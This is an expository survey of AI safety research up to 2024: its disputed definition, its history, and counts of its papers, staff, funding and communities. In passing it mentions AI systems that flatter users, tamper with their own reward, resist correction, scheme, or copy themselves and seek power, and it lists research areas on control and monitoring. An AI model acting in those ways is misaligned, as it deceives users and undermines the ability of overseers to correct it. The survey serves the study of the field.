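# AI safety and risk research in 2024, and how it changed from the field's early years

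## What AI safety research is and how it began

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These harms range from a chatbot helping someone build a weapon to people losing control of machines more capable than themselves. Computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy specialists work in the field, at universities, companies, charities and government bodies. They disagree about what the field includes.

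Much of the discussion concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, describe the problem more broadly, as whether a system's programmed objective matches the objectives of the relevant people or of humanity as a whole. The difference matters because developers, users and the public can want incompatible things. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Misalignment is one possible source of existential risk, but most misaligned systems, such as a chatbot that flatters people who asked for criticism, do not threaten anyone's survival. A system that does what its user intends can also be very dangerous if the user is malicious.

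### Language models

By 2024 the field centred on language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

Training starts with random parameters and a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. At each step, the training software gives the network a passage and checks the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats the process over billions or trillions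 of tokens. To generate text, a program samples one token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

A network at this stage continues text in the style of its sources and may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further on written examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model according to a learned prediction of what people prefer. No one writes the resulting behaviour down as a list of rules, so developers learn what a model will do largely by testing it. Much safety research exists for that reason.

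### The dispute over the field's limits

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the widest account of the field. They defend the "Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This covers studies of racial bias in hiring algorithms as much as studies of how AI might help terrorists, along with work on misinformation, privacy and the concentration of economic power. It excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people whom a system has already harmed, and on new forms of political representation, because such research has aims other than reducing harm.

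Many safety researchers would accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think these researchers do not follow it in practice, and point to two habits of speech. The first is treating catastrophe from future systems as the field's main or only subject. For example, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues defines "the AI safety problem" as the possibility that advanced systems threaten human survival or permanently disempower humanity. The second is treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood and proposes ways to reduce them. This approach would exclude philosophical arguments about what intelligent agents would want and proposals for licensing laws, since neither uses an engineer's methods.

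As evidence for these habits, they quote papers, websites and mission statements. The quotations show that prominent people talk this way, but not how many do, and some of the readings are open to question. For example, the researcher Richard Ngo writes of "AGI safety", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take him to mean the whole discipline, but he could as easily mean one part of it.

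*What Is AI Safety?* argues for the wide definition partly because it explains what the field's varied research has in common. Philosophical work on whether agents tend to seek power and software that flags abnormal inputs share little except the aim of reducing harm from AI. A definition in terms of catastrophe would also exclude much of the field's standard technical work, which deals with existing systems and largely does not depend on how serious the harm is. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text they learned from contained both.

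The rest of the case is practical. If researchers and funders ranked projects only by how much harm each would prevent, work on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority but would still come first wherever it prevented the most harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it often would not. Their argument works only if somebody can make this ranking, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and that is much of what the two sides disagree about. A person who thinks a catastrophe is likely may reasonably want a field that protects such work from competition with work on harms that are easier to measure.

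Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similar conclusion from a review of mostly peer-reviewed papers. They worry that defining AI safety by existential risk drives away researchers with other motives, misleads the public about what the field does, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the extreme predictions. The largest group of papers in their review dealt with noise and outliers in data rather than human extinction. But their method favours that result, because their search terms included "robust", the usual word in papers about noisy data, and they left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where researchers worried about extinction often publish. The review shows that a large body of ordinary reliability research shares the vocabulary of safety, but it can't show what people who call themselves AI safety researchers mostly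 do.

By 2024 the ambiguity had reached legislation. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compared the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, where safety covers discrimination and bias in ordinary use, with California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed and which concerned mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could be safe under one document but not the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough that groups can cooperate around it without agreeing on what it means.

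By 2021, researchers had split into separate communities. AI ethics, which covers fairness, accountability and present social harms, had its own annual conference. Andrus and colleagues noted that year that AI safety still had none and that its researchers met in workshops at larger machine-learning events. They traced the split to the danger each group started from, which was inequality for AI ethics and extinction for AI safety.

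### From Wiener to ChatGPT

The fear of losing control of machines is much older than the field. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and become dangerous in doing so. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His example was a real program that learned checkers from the record of its games and could beat the man who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play.

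Wiener thought two difficulties followed. A machine may act so fast that its operators find out too late that they should have switched it off. It may also pursue its instructions to a result nobody wanted. For example, a bottle factory set to maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine that learned war from a game with badly chosen rules could win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people had better be sure they give such a machine "the purpose which we really desire", which is essentially what researchers now call the alignment problem.

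In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave a reason to think the problem might arrive suddenly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he added the proviso that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

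Organised work began in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption while studying what he called the Friendly AI problem, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

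The change may have been more gradual than this account suggests. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and it released a draft of "Creating Friendly AI" in April 2001. From about 2006 to 2012, it focused on building communities interested in existential risk and clear reasoning. It shifted its main effort to agent foundations only in 2013. This is the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, aimed at making advanced AI controllable.

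The other early centre, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), also began with other subjects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford University in 2005, and its first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, recalls in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its first years the institute had three salaried research staff besides the director, and sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. AI became a major focus only around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. FHI hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

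AI safety reached a wider audience among AI researchers in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a charity founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter signed by many AI experts. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), the letter called research on making AI robust and beneficial important and timely. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for a research programme on the same theme. The field's early years run from the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000 to this conference. During that period, a small number of people, most of them outside mainstream computer science, did much of the work described as AI safety research.

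Companies then took up the subject. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, already had ties to the older circle through its co-founder Demis Hassabis, who had spoken at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011. OpenAI opened in San Francisco in December 2015. Both formed safety teams. In 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential list of technical questions. In 2017, researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI jointly published a method of training systems from human preferences that led to the RLHF used on language models. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) still called AGI safety "emerging".

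With large language models, researchers who had reasoned about hypothetical general-purpose systems now had broadly capable ones to test. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of its former employees founded Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in 2021. Wang dates the growing emphasis on safety in AI policy to ChatGPT. The abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 surprised some of the staff at MIRI, as did the readiness of the public and policymakers to discuss extinction. In 2023 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research.

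### Conceptual, empirical and governance work

The research that came out of this history supports its conclusions in different ways. Conceptual work uses argument or proof. For instance, Bostrom and others have asked whether intelligent agents would have reasons to gather resources regardless of their final goals, a question researchers can study without running any AI system.

Empirical work uses experiments with AI systems or observations of them. A good example is "sandwiching", an idea Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues proposed using it to test methods for supervising AI on work that humans cannot easily check. Experimenters choose a task at which the model is better than a lay person but worse than an expert. The lay person supervises the model using the method being tested, and the expert then judges how well the model did what was wanted. If the method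 succeeds, it may also succeed on tasks for which no human expert exists, although the experiment cannot establish that.

Governance researchers study the laws, institutions, company policies and agreements that shape AI development. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention proposals to license models based on how much computation is used to train them.

These kinds of research overlap. For example, a proposal to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge starts as an argument about what the judge could detect, and becomes an experiment once somebody runs it. Governance research can also use philosophy or measurement.

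According to a common account, the field began with conceptual work and has since moved towards experiments and governance. MIRI's history fits this account closely, though MIRI is only one organisation, and an unusual one. It worked on mathematical theory from 2013, started an engineering-heavy programme in 2017 that its leaders judged by the end of 2020 to have largely failed, and turned to policy in 2023. *What Is AI Safety?* says that most technical work in AI safety is now empirical, but gives no count.

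We test the claim that AI safety research moved from mainly conceptual work in 2000–2015 towards empirical and governance work by 2024. The answer also depends on how the field is defined, which is disputed. If it includes decades of research on classifiers that withstand noisy data, then a large part of it was empirical all along. If it includes only people who set out to prevent loss of control or catastrophe, the change could be large, though conceptual work might have grown in volume while its share shrank.

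## Counts of papers, researchers and money

Several people have tried to measure AI safety research by counting papers, staff or dollars. Their totals for the same year can differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because they define the field differently, so a total means little unless the reader knows the definition behind it.

### Papers at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their main work at peer-reviewed conferences, and three of the most important are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A count from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that these three accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety, meaning misalignment and risks from frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general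 capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

| Year | Share on safety | Safety papers among all accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

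The largest proportional jump came in 2024, when the number of safety papers more than tripled. The borders between the four classes are fuzzy, and a model given only titles and abstracts will misclassify some papers. But *Whose Safety?* (2026), a separate count covering a larger set of venues, gives similar shares of 0.5% in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers over the same period, so safety research had roughly caught up by 2025.

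The 2026 classification also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains.

| Subdomain | Papers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | What a neural network computes internally |
| Alignment training | 457 | Training models to behave as intended |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Resistance to inputs designed to cause errors |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave |
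| Safeguards | 199 | Defences that block harmful requests or outputs |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Supervising AI on work that humans cannot easily check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Whether a model can do things that enable serious harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | Watching running systems for bad behaviour |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Risks from AI systems interacting |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Models that mislead people |
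| Agent foundations | 27 | Mathematics of idealised reasoning agents |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Laws, institutions and company policies |
| Control | 9 | Limiting the harm a misaligned model could do |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | How and when advanced AI may arrive |
| Model organisms | 5 | Models made to misbehave so that researchers can study them |
| Biorisk | 3 | Help with biological weapons |
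| AI welfare | 2 | Whether AI systems have interests of their own |

About 91% of these papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals mostly describe the field after ChatGPT's release. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on dangerous capabilities, deception and monitoring grew from almost nothing.

Policy and governance make up about 1% of the papers, and so does agent foundations. These shares are poor measures of how much research exists in either area. Governance researchers mostly write reports and articles for policy and law audiences, and the conferences accept far more experiments than theory. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), 92% of the 56,800 papers at five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 were empirical. A safety paper at one of them would probably be empirical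 too, regardless of what safety researchers were doing elsewhere.

The 2026 count also records whether each paper's affiliations or acknowledgements include a backer from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had a listed backer. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved did (16%). With only nine papers, the 2019 share is sensitive to small changes, and would have been 33% if three of them had had a backer. Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had one, so the share for the years before 2026 taken together was around a third. The fall is probably real, but smaller than the comparison with 2019 suggests. Most of the growth has come from researchers with no visible tie to the organisations that specialise in safety.

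### How the definition changes the count

The best-known figure for the field's size is much older than these and uses a wider definition. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research.

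ETO counts research on making AI systems do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects in real conditions. This includes work on explainability, bias, noisy data, testing deployed systems and cooperation between people and AI. CSET staff first labelled a set of articles by hand. The team then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, kept those that were right at least 74% of the time, and used them to roughly label a much larger set. They trained a classifier on the rough labels and used it to sort every English-language AI article in CSET's collection. ETO warns that the classifier produces false positives and that the totals are estimates.

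ETO's 2% is close to the conference count's 1.5% for 2023 only by coincidence. ETO counts far more safety articles, but also far more AI articles overall. Its total and percentage imply more than two million AI articles over six years, while the three conferences accepted about 22,700 papers from 2019 to 2023.

The wider and narrower measures of safety research differ more in their trends than in their levels. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, an earlier edition, also found that safety made up 2% of AI research, with about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022. Safety research in this wider sense roughly quadrupled over the period each edition covered, but AI research as a whole was also growing fast. At the three conferences, the share of safety papers in the narrower sense rose about twelvefold between 2019 and 2024. The recent surge seems to be in research on misalignment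 and frontier models, while ordinary reliability research has grown more or less in step with AI. In more recent ETO data, much of the wider literature's growth came from outside the United States. Between 2019 and 2024, articles with American authors grew by 66% and those with Chinese authors by 365%.

The share can also be much higher when it is calculated from a narrower set of papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers only papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability account for 255 of 1,272 papers from companies (20%) and 438 of 3,140 from universities (14%).

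Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for safety research in CSET's existing clusters of scientific papers that cite one another. They found 42 AI clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained safety keywords. They read titles to cut these to 13, then sampled each and dropped those in which fewer than 40% of papers seemed relevant. The remaining eight held 15,197 papers, with about 6,200 in clusters on robustness, 5,000 on interpretability and 4,000 on reward learning (methods by which a system learns what its objective should be). One cluster of 4,406 papers dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Toner and Acharya defined AI safety as technical research, so they did not search for legal or political work.

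Riedel and Deibel's 2020 *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* is at the narrow end of these counts. It included a paper only if concern about transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change society on a very large scale) had directly prompted it, and left out anything that researchers would probably have written anyway. This rule excluded most work on adversarial examples but allowed unreviewed manuscripts and white papers. Riedel and Deibel found about 360 such items from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a focus on safety. They admit that judging motive is subjective, but abstracts often hide the motive, so relying on them would miss work by people who avoided mentioning advanced AI for the sake of appearances.

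Counts of AI safety papers for 2019 vary so widely that they can support either the claim that the field was tiny before ChatGPT or the claim that it was already substantial. The conference count includes nine safety papers, and Riedel and Deibel's database includes 92 technical ones from all organisations. ETO's total implies about 4,000 articles for that year, if growth was steady.

### Experiments and theory in published work

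The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh comes closest to a count of methods. In a search completed on 1 November 2023, they found 2,666 papers in two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. They added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After reading titles and abstracts, then full texts, they kept the 383 that were mainly about AI, gave a clear need for safe AI as their motivation, and offered something useful beyond a single application.

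They called a paper applied if data supported its conclusions, and theoretical if its conclusions came from analysis, proof, philosophical argument, a literature review or an untested framework. This is close to the division between empirical and conceptual work, except that literature reviews counted as theoretical though they may summarise experiments. Applied algorithms were the largest group, and included classifiers that cope with wrongly labelled data and methods for making a network forget part of what it learned. Simulations of agents learning to act safely came next, followed by frameworks for testing and evaluating systems. About 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. Philosophy was a small separate category.

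Of the types of risk, "undesirable behavior" had the fewest papers. They included proofs about agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction, and the few papers on extinction. The early institutes worked mostly on these subjects, but their work had little presence in the peer-reviewed literature, partly because much of it was published elsewhere.

Company research looks even more empirical. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. The papers came from the companies' websites and a preprint server, and all were relevant to building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Improving human feedback accounted for 39% of them, interpretability for 24%, robustness for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%. Only two papers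 dealt with safety by design, which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways, and none dealt with multi-agent safety or with controlling models that may be misaligned.

Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, and companies have reasons not to publish some of their work. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful to competitors, and a paper on defences could help an attacker. Delaney and colleagues also excluded governance research. *Real-World Gaps* included it and found that policy and governance had a consistently low priority in company research.

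By 2024, most published technical research on AI safety was empirical, but it is harder to show that this was a change. The conference count starts in 2019, ETO's totals in 2017 and Riedel and Deibel's systematic coverage in 2016, all after the period in which conceptual work is supposed to have dominated. Toner and Acharya's citation clusters go back further, and they found almost no papers in the robustness clusters before 2014 and rapid growth from about 2017. This suggests that the modern literature on robustness was not yet large in the field's early years, though the method would miss older papers that later researchers seldom cited. Data on staff and budgets are better evidence about the people who set out to prevent a catastrophe in the early period.

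### Researchers

The most detailed headcounts are estimates of full-time equivalents (FTEs), a unit in which two half-time researchers count as one. In 2022, one person estimated that there were about 300 FTEs in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work, which covers governance, policy and studies of the field itself. AI safety here means work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. In 2025, the same person estimated that there were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, at 67 active technical and 49 non-technical organisations. Growth at a constant percentage rate between the two estimates would imply roughly 480 technical and 290 non-technical FTEs in 2024.

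The estimate came from listing organisations and making an informed guess at each one's FTEs from its staff page, LinkedIn profile and publications. Small mistakes add up. The 2025 version listed one organisation twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. Large companies are a bigger problem because many of their employees spend only part of their time on safety. The estimate gave Google DeepMind 30 FTEs, while a reader thought its safety team had more than 40 people.

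On these numbers, non-technical work grew from a quarter of the field to 45% in three years. Both figures are uncertain. A critic of the 2022 list thought it should have counted about 55 non-technical researchers instead of 100, which would make the growth larger. The 2025 list includes advocacy, which is not research, and organisations that the earlier list missed. However, the number of Google Scholar profiles with the label "AI governance" also rose, from 45 to more than 300. The rise of governance work is therefore clear in the headcounts, though it hardly shows at the conferences.

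The figures for the early years are less reliable because nobody counted staff at the time. The 2025 estimate uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 FTEs ever since it was founded in 2010. But DeepMind's technical safety group had only three or four FTEs at the end of 2016, most of whom had just arrived, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

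In the 2022 model, each organisation started small and grew linearly. That model gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while the newer one gives more than 100 for 2016 and about 50 for 2015. A researcher who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30, and the person who made the estimate agreed that 50 was too high. Overestimating the early figures makes later growth look slower. Growth to 600 over ten years is about 28% a year when starting from 50, but about 35% when starting from 30.

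Back-projection can also misrepresent what researchers worked on. It applies an organisation's present classification to its whole history, so a group that changed its subject, as MIRI did when it turned to policy, may be in the wrong category for its early years.

### Money

Funding records show the field's early work most clearly, because there were so few organisations to track. AI Impacts added up the budgets of groups that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. These groups spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and were forecast to spend $10.5 million in 2017.

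In 2014, almost all of the money went to FHI and MIRI, in roughly equal parts. FHI mainly studied humanity's long-term prospects and did only limited technical work. MIRI had a technical agenda but paid little attention to deep learning, the method behind modern language models. Research by people who saw themselves as preventing a catastrophe was therefore overwhelmingly conceptual. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, and technical work at companies accounted for about $1.6 million, a quarter of the total. The company figures are rough because they assume each researcher cost $300,000. If a researcher moved from a charity to a company, the spending measured for them could rise several times over even if they did no more work.

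Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism (a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources), then became the main funder. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* puts its total grants in the field at $330 million by 2023. Consistent with the headcounts, the paper also describes a large shift from technical research towards policy and governance after ChatGPT, and reports that Open Philanthropy quickly increased its grants for such work.

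*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $111.2 million in grants from the main funders in 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of this, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, gave $13.2 million. The total excludes company safety teams, which spend an estimated $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That estimate multiplies the teams' staff by average pay and doubles the result for overheads. The grant total covers only work on risks from advanced AI, and leaves out most university research and the £100 million that the British government announced in 2023 for a taskforce on large AI models. The overview cites a rough estimate that the academic contribution is about as large as that of effective altruism, even after a heavy discount for research that bears only indirectly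 on advanced AI.

The largest entry, for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), may be much too low. The funder's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for 2024, more than two and a half times as much. That figure covers commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field), so scope may explain some of the difference. The lower figure also relies on published grants, and not every grant is public. Using the funder's own number would raise the 2024 total to about $216 million. With either figure, funding was at least 60 times its 2014 level, though the early figures measure spending and the later ones mostly measure grants.

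Spending has grown faster since. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. Its giving to all causes in 2025 came to just over $1 billion, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the whole sector, lists donations totalling about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The 2026 total also includes $250 million that the OpenAI Foundation, a charity with a large stake in OpenAI, may spend on a programme that also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

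## The research communities and how they relate

In 2024, the researchers behind these papers and grants worked in several communities that differed in what they studied, where they published and who paid them. Many people belonged to more than one, so the table describes typical cases.

| Community | Main subjects | Where its members published | Who paid them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalists and effective altruists | Loss of control, forecasts of AI progress, agent foundations | LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum | Donors with ties to effective altruism |
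| Company safety teams | Human feedback, interpretability, safety evaluations | Company websites, preprints, conferences | Their employers |
| University machine-learning groups | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and similar conferences | Universities, governments, companies, some donors |
| Independent non-profits and training programmes | Dangerous capabilities, deception, control, training newcomers | Preprints, their own websites, web forums | Mostly donors with ties to effective altruism |
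| AI ethics and sociotechnical researchers | Discrimination, accountability, surveillance, labour | Two specialist conferences, FAccT and AIES | Mainly universities, governments and foundations |
| Safety researchers in China | Alignment training, safety benchmarks, defences | International conferences and preprints | Universities, state-backed laboratories, companies |

The oldest safety community grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. Its members call themselves rationalists because they try to reason more accurately and notice their own biases, and many are also effective altruists. They gather on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, working in alignment is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, and writers must earn the trust of existing members.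 Both forums offer quick, detailed discussion that is rare in academic venues, but some established academics regard LessWrong's users as overconfident amateurs.

Company teams could study the most capable models from the inside, though some of their staff had little more access than academics. The teams had less control than academics over what they published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. He thought this affected which projects people took on. This is one anonymous account, but it is another reason to doubt that published papers show everything company staff study.

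University groups were freer to publish but could not afford to train frontier models. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on alignment and existential risk as "very fringe". Large academic literatures on robustness and interpretability had developed anyway, because researchers can want reliable classifiers whatever they think about existential risk.

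Independent non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research tried to work faster than universities while avoiding commercial pressure. METR, which tests frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded. Training programmes such as MATS pair early-career researchers with mentors. American government agencies had little interest in funding alignment research, so most of these organisations relied on a few donors, mainly Open Philanthropy.

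AI ethics researchers published mainly at two conferences that began in 2018, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). Many took a sociotechnical approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, they might ask whether a hiring algorithm discriminates and whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

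Researchers at Chinese centres, including Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, worked on many of the same technical problems as Western groups. For example, a team at Peking University developed Safe RLHF, a version of RLHF that trains one model to predict how helpful an answer is and another to predict how harmful it is. Chinese and Western researchers also had some direct contact. In March 2024, scientists from both groups, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed limits on AI systems that copy themselves or seek power.

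### One epistemic community?

Critics often treat the rationalist and effective altruist circle as the core of the field. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues gave the fullest version of this view in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", published in *First Monday* in 2024. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. In this qualitative study, they described and interpreted the community's practices instead of measuring them.

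"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" examines four parts of the AI safety community: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, the paper describes a hypothetical computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a student group, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student then notices that the same community is shaping how companies, journalists and governments think about AI. The paper also discusses the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund gave the community large sums in 2022 before the exchange went bankrupt that year.

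Ahmed and colleagues conclude that overlapping groups have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". These groups share an interest in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. According to the summary published by Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the work, members will keep influencing the global discussion of AI because they are spread across companies, universities and policy organisations. Wang goes further, saying that the community's culture drives much of current research and policymaking.

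The study makes a good case that the community exists and that its practices reinforce one another. The claim about influence is harder to establish, because a community can have members in an organisation without changing what it does. In May 2024, Frazier discussed a roadmap for AI policy from a bipartisan group of American senators in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024). The roadmap drew headlines for its focus on innovation, but it also had a section on safeguarding against AI risks, which Frazier took as a sign of the community's political relevance. The senators could have had other reasons to include that section.

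Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth. AI ethics has its own conferences, foundations and career networks, so some of what they describe may be normal for any young field with a moral purpose. Their description also now fits a smaller part of the literature, since most recent safety papers at the large conferences have no visible tie to the community they describe.

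### Measuring the gap between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separately safety and ethics researchers work. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. Each paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that are safety keywords. A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. An author's score is calculated the same way from all their papers combined.

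Roytburg and Miller then linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. They measured homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself, as the share of these links that join two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. This share was 83.1%. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were within safety, and of those involving an ethics researcher, 68.2% were within ethics.

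They interpret the 83.1% as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but their own table of authors contradicts this. Of the 4,564 people with two or more papers, 27.0% were pure safety authors, 22.0% were pure ethics authors and 51.0% were mixed. On these definitions, a pure safety author cannot have written a paper with a pure ethics author, because the paper would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. Every link between safety and ethics must therefore involve a mixed author.

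For every 100 links across the divide, the safety figure implies about 277 links within safety, and the ethics figure implies about 214 within ethics. Together, these within-group links make up 83.1% of all links, exactly the published total, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have put each mixed author on one side, presumably the side with more of that person's keywords. Counting links between two mixed authors as in-group links could also produce that total. Neither method measures exclusive specialists alone, so the 83.1% is better read as evidence that people who lean the same way mostly work together.

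Even this may exaggerate the separation, because the papers that create the links also determine the authors' labels. A safety paper with five authors creates ten links between them and pushes all five scores towards safety. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling removes this dependence, so the comparison can't correct for it.

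The 51.0% figure probably overstates the overlap. An author counts as mixed with just one keyword from the other list, and the safety list includes common words such as "testing" and "validation". A fairness researcher who validates a method could be counted as mixed without reading any safety research. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed.

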